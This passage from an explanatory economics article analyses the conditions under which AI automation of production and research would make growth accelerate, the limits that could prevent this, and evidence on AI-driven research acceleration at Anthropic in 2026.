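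- **Other technology (f_A/((1 − α)β_A)).** Technology elsewhere improves by f_A/β_A%. Output rises by 1/(1 − α) times as much, because a more productive economy also builds up more capital.

The sum is the further percentage increase in effective compute that results from an initial 1% increase. If it is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the last, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the feedback only amplifies growth from other sources, such as a growing population. At a sum of 0.5, for example, the feedback doubles that growth.

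Restrepo's fully automated economy always meets the condition. AI does all the production, so the first term is 1, and research adds 1/β, for a total of 1 + 1/β. His formula multiplies compute growth by this same number. If compute growth is set outside the model, the multiplier only makes output grow faster than compute, but if compute is paid for out of output, any multiplier above 1 makes growth accelerate.

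Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if AI does 13% of the work in all sectors, 17% of software and hardware research, or 20% of hardware research alone. These thresholds assume that β is 0.2 for hardware, 1 for software and 3.1 for other technology, and that capital earns a third of income. They are low mainly because of hardware research, through which full automation would contribute 5 to the sum, compared with 1 through production, 1 through software research and 0.5 through other research.

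A β of 0.2 for hardware matches Bloom and colleagues' estimate for computer chips, but they counted transistors per chip, not computation per dollar. If research grew at 7% a year, as in their data, Epoch AI's estimate of a 30% annual improvement in the cost-effectiveness of AI chips would imply a β of 0.27. The 8% annual improvement that Thompson and colleagues report for microprocessors between 2008 and 2013 would imply a β of about 0.9. The next table shows how these differences in β affect the thresholds.

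| Work that AI automates | Threshold if hardware β is 0.2 | If it is 0.27 | If it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors equally | 13% | 16% | 28% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 21% | 48% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% | 27% | 91% |

An explosion driven by hardware research alone therefore depends on chips continuing to improve quickly, but the result for a fully automated economy does not, because production alone contributes 1 and any research adds to it.

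With β at 1, automating all software research and nothing else brings the sum to exactly 1, so growth accelerates only if some other work is automated too. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The sum is then about 1.3, and the model reaches infinite output within six years. The condition determines only whether growth accelerates, and the time is short because recent AI progress has been fast.

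The simulation also depends on how easily AI's work can replace what people still do. The condition adds up fixed shares, which is valid if the elasticity of substitution σ is 1. If σ is below 1 and people kept 95% of production work, software could keep improving, but output would soon reach a ceiling. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Their result then depends on an assumption about the speed of automation, which is just as uncertain as σ.

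Erdil and Besiroglu derive a simpler condition. They combine all technology into one level and all the inputs that investment can expand, including AI workers, into one stock. Growth accelerates if

r + d > 1

where r is the return to research, p/β in the notation used so far, and d is the percentage by which output rises when the expandable inputs rise by 1%. Restrepo's constant returns to scale imply that d is 1. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for r, any d above 0.68 is enough. The later estimate of 0.25 by Erdil and colleagues raises the minimum to 0.75.

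The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which Epoch AI released in 2025, makes automation depend on investment. Spending buys compute, better algorithms make that compute more effective, and AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows. The resulting output pays for more investment. GATE also includes costs that rise when companies expand investment quickly, so if they suddenly want more compute, they build it gradually.

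### Slower growth or no explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against explosive growth, which they define as growth above 30% a year, whether or not it accelerates. They conclude that none decisively rules it out, and see about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They name regulation and scarce inputs such as land and energy among the main reasons for doubt. Some of the limits in this debate would only slow growth, while others would keep it from accelerating.

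**Energy and materials.** As long as an economy can build more power stations and mines, they are just another use for investment. They make compute more expensive, which lowers m and delays the explosion. The effect is different if the supply is fixed. Suppose energy accounts for a share e of costs in both production and research, and σ is 1. A 1% increase in compute then comes back as an increase of

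(1 − e) × (1 + 1/β) percent

With β = 3.1, this exceeds 1% if e is below 24%, so growth still accelerates when a fixed energy supply accounts for a tenth of costs. If e is above 24%, the feedback fades and growth eventually stops.

If σ is below 1, a fixed energy supply eventually stops growth, because energy's share of costs rises as energy becomes scarcer. Computers and machines can become more energy-efficient, but every physical process needs some minimum amount of energy. A σ below 1 is therefore the more realistic assumption once the economy can no longer expand its energy supply. Physical limits on compute would end an explosion for the same reason.

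**Construction delays.** New compute takes time to build, so the amount added this year depends on output when it was ordered. A longer delay reduces growth more when growth is fast, because the economy was much smaller at the time of the order. The next table gives the growth rate of compute at different technology levels, treating technology as constant during the delay.

| Technology level (start = 1) | No delay | One-year delay | Three-year delay |
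|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| 10 | 300% | 105% | 56% |
| 100 | 3,000% | 249% | 110% |

A fixed delay turns a Type II explosion into a Type I explosion. Growth still accelerates without limit, but much more slowly, and output can no longer become infinite at a finite date.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that even delays of a few years reduce the predicted growth rate only slightly. They model the delay as a gradual response, so some spending adds AI workers almost immediately. With a minimum construction time, the reduction is larger, especially when growth is fast.

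**Chip factories.** A shortage of factories slows compute growth until companies build more of them. But an automated industry may need some minimum time to double its capacity, however advanced its technology. If chip factories, and the machines that make their equipment, took at least a year to double, compute could never grow faster than 69% a year.

A maximum of this kind would prevent an explosion and restore Restrepo's result. Compute growth would rise until it reached the maximum and then stay there. With β = 3.1, output would then grow at a constant 92% a year. Restrepo's assumption of a constant g_Q is easiest to defend if there is such a maximum, but he does not derive one, and nobody knows how high it would be.

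Growth also stops accelerating if the economy spends a shrinking share of its output on compute. To keep compute growth constant, the share must fall as fast as technology improves. If technology improves by 10% a year, a share that starts at 20% must fall to 10% after seven years and to 0.13% after 50.

High returns alone are unlikely to cause such a fall in investment. In the standard model of saving, with automated production and no research, the share of output that people invest approaches 1/γ as the return on investment rises, where γ measures how quickly extra output loses value as people get richer. With γ = 2, people would invest about half of output. Investment could still fall if owners of compute expected governments to tax away their gains, or if governments restricted new data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth but would generally need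 lasting global coordination, because AI would be so profitable and keeps getting cheaper to develop.

**Work that stays human.** Essential tasks that only people can do have the same effect as a fixed energy supply. With β = 3.1 and σ = 1, growth still accelerates if people keep less than 24% of the work in production and research. If σ is below 1, any fixed set of essential human tasks eventually stops growth from accelerating. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for example, growth explodes if machines take over every task but not if people keep 3% of them.

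### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff at METR, an evaluation organisation, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed around 15 people at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

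The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The journalists Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the assessment as finding as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

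METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Its staff saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more, and they say they may have missed important ones.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also focuses on tasks with easily verified answers, so progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. The comparison could exaggerate the acceleration if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and a 12-month average understates those.

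A one-time doubling of research input would double the rate of progress for a while, so a doubling in speed does not show that the feedback sustains itself. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, in less than a year AI may be able to improve itself with little human help. That forecast depends on progress continuing to speed up, and one year at a higher rate is little evidence that it will.

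Some of the acceleration may also come from computers rather than from AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much research labour, including the work of AI, if compute stays fixed, or twice as much of both labour and compute. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from about 80% to less than half.

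METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, which is used to build the models, did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used to test ideas. If he is right, the speed of AI research depends heavily on spending, and progress would slow if companies could no longer expand their research compute.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic also measured AI's share of its research, and found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in 2026, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. More than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person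 supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

The 26% exceeds all three of Davidson and colleagues' thresholds, but each threshold requires AI to automate hardware research. Even if all the work Claude leads counted as automated, and the rest of the industry matched it, the software term in their condition would be only 0.26 when β for software is 1. That is about a quarter of what software research would need to sustain acceleration alone. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is higher, at about 60% of the required strength.

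All of this evidence concerns feedback within AI research. In an economy where output pays for compute, better AI must also raise output, and that output must pay for faster growth in compute. AI companies' revenue is growing quickly, which lets them buy more compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

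Customers can pay for AI by spending less on other things, so AI companies' revenue can grow much faster than the economy. Capital spending on AI is only about 1% of world output and can rise for several years even if total output hardly accelerates. Compute growth has not accelerated along with Anthropic's research. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did in 2023.
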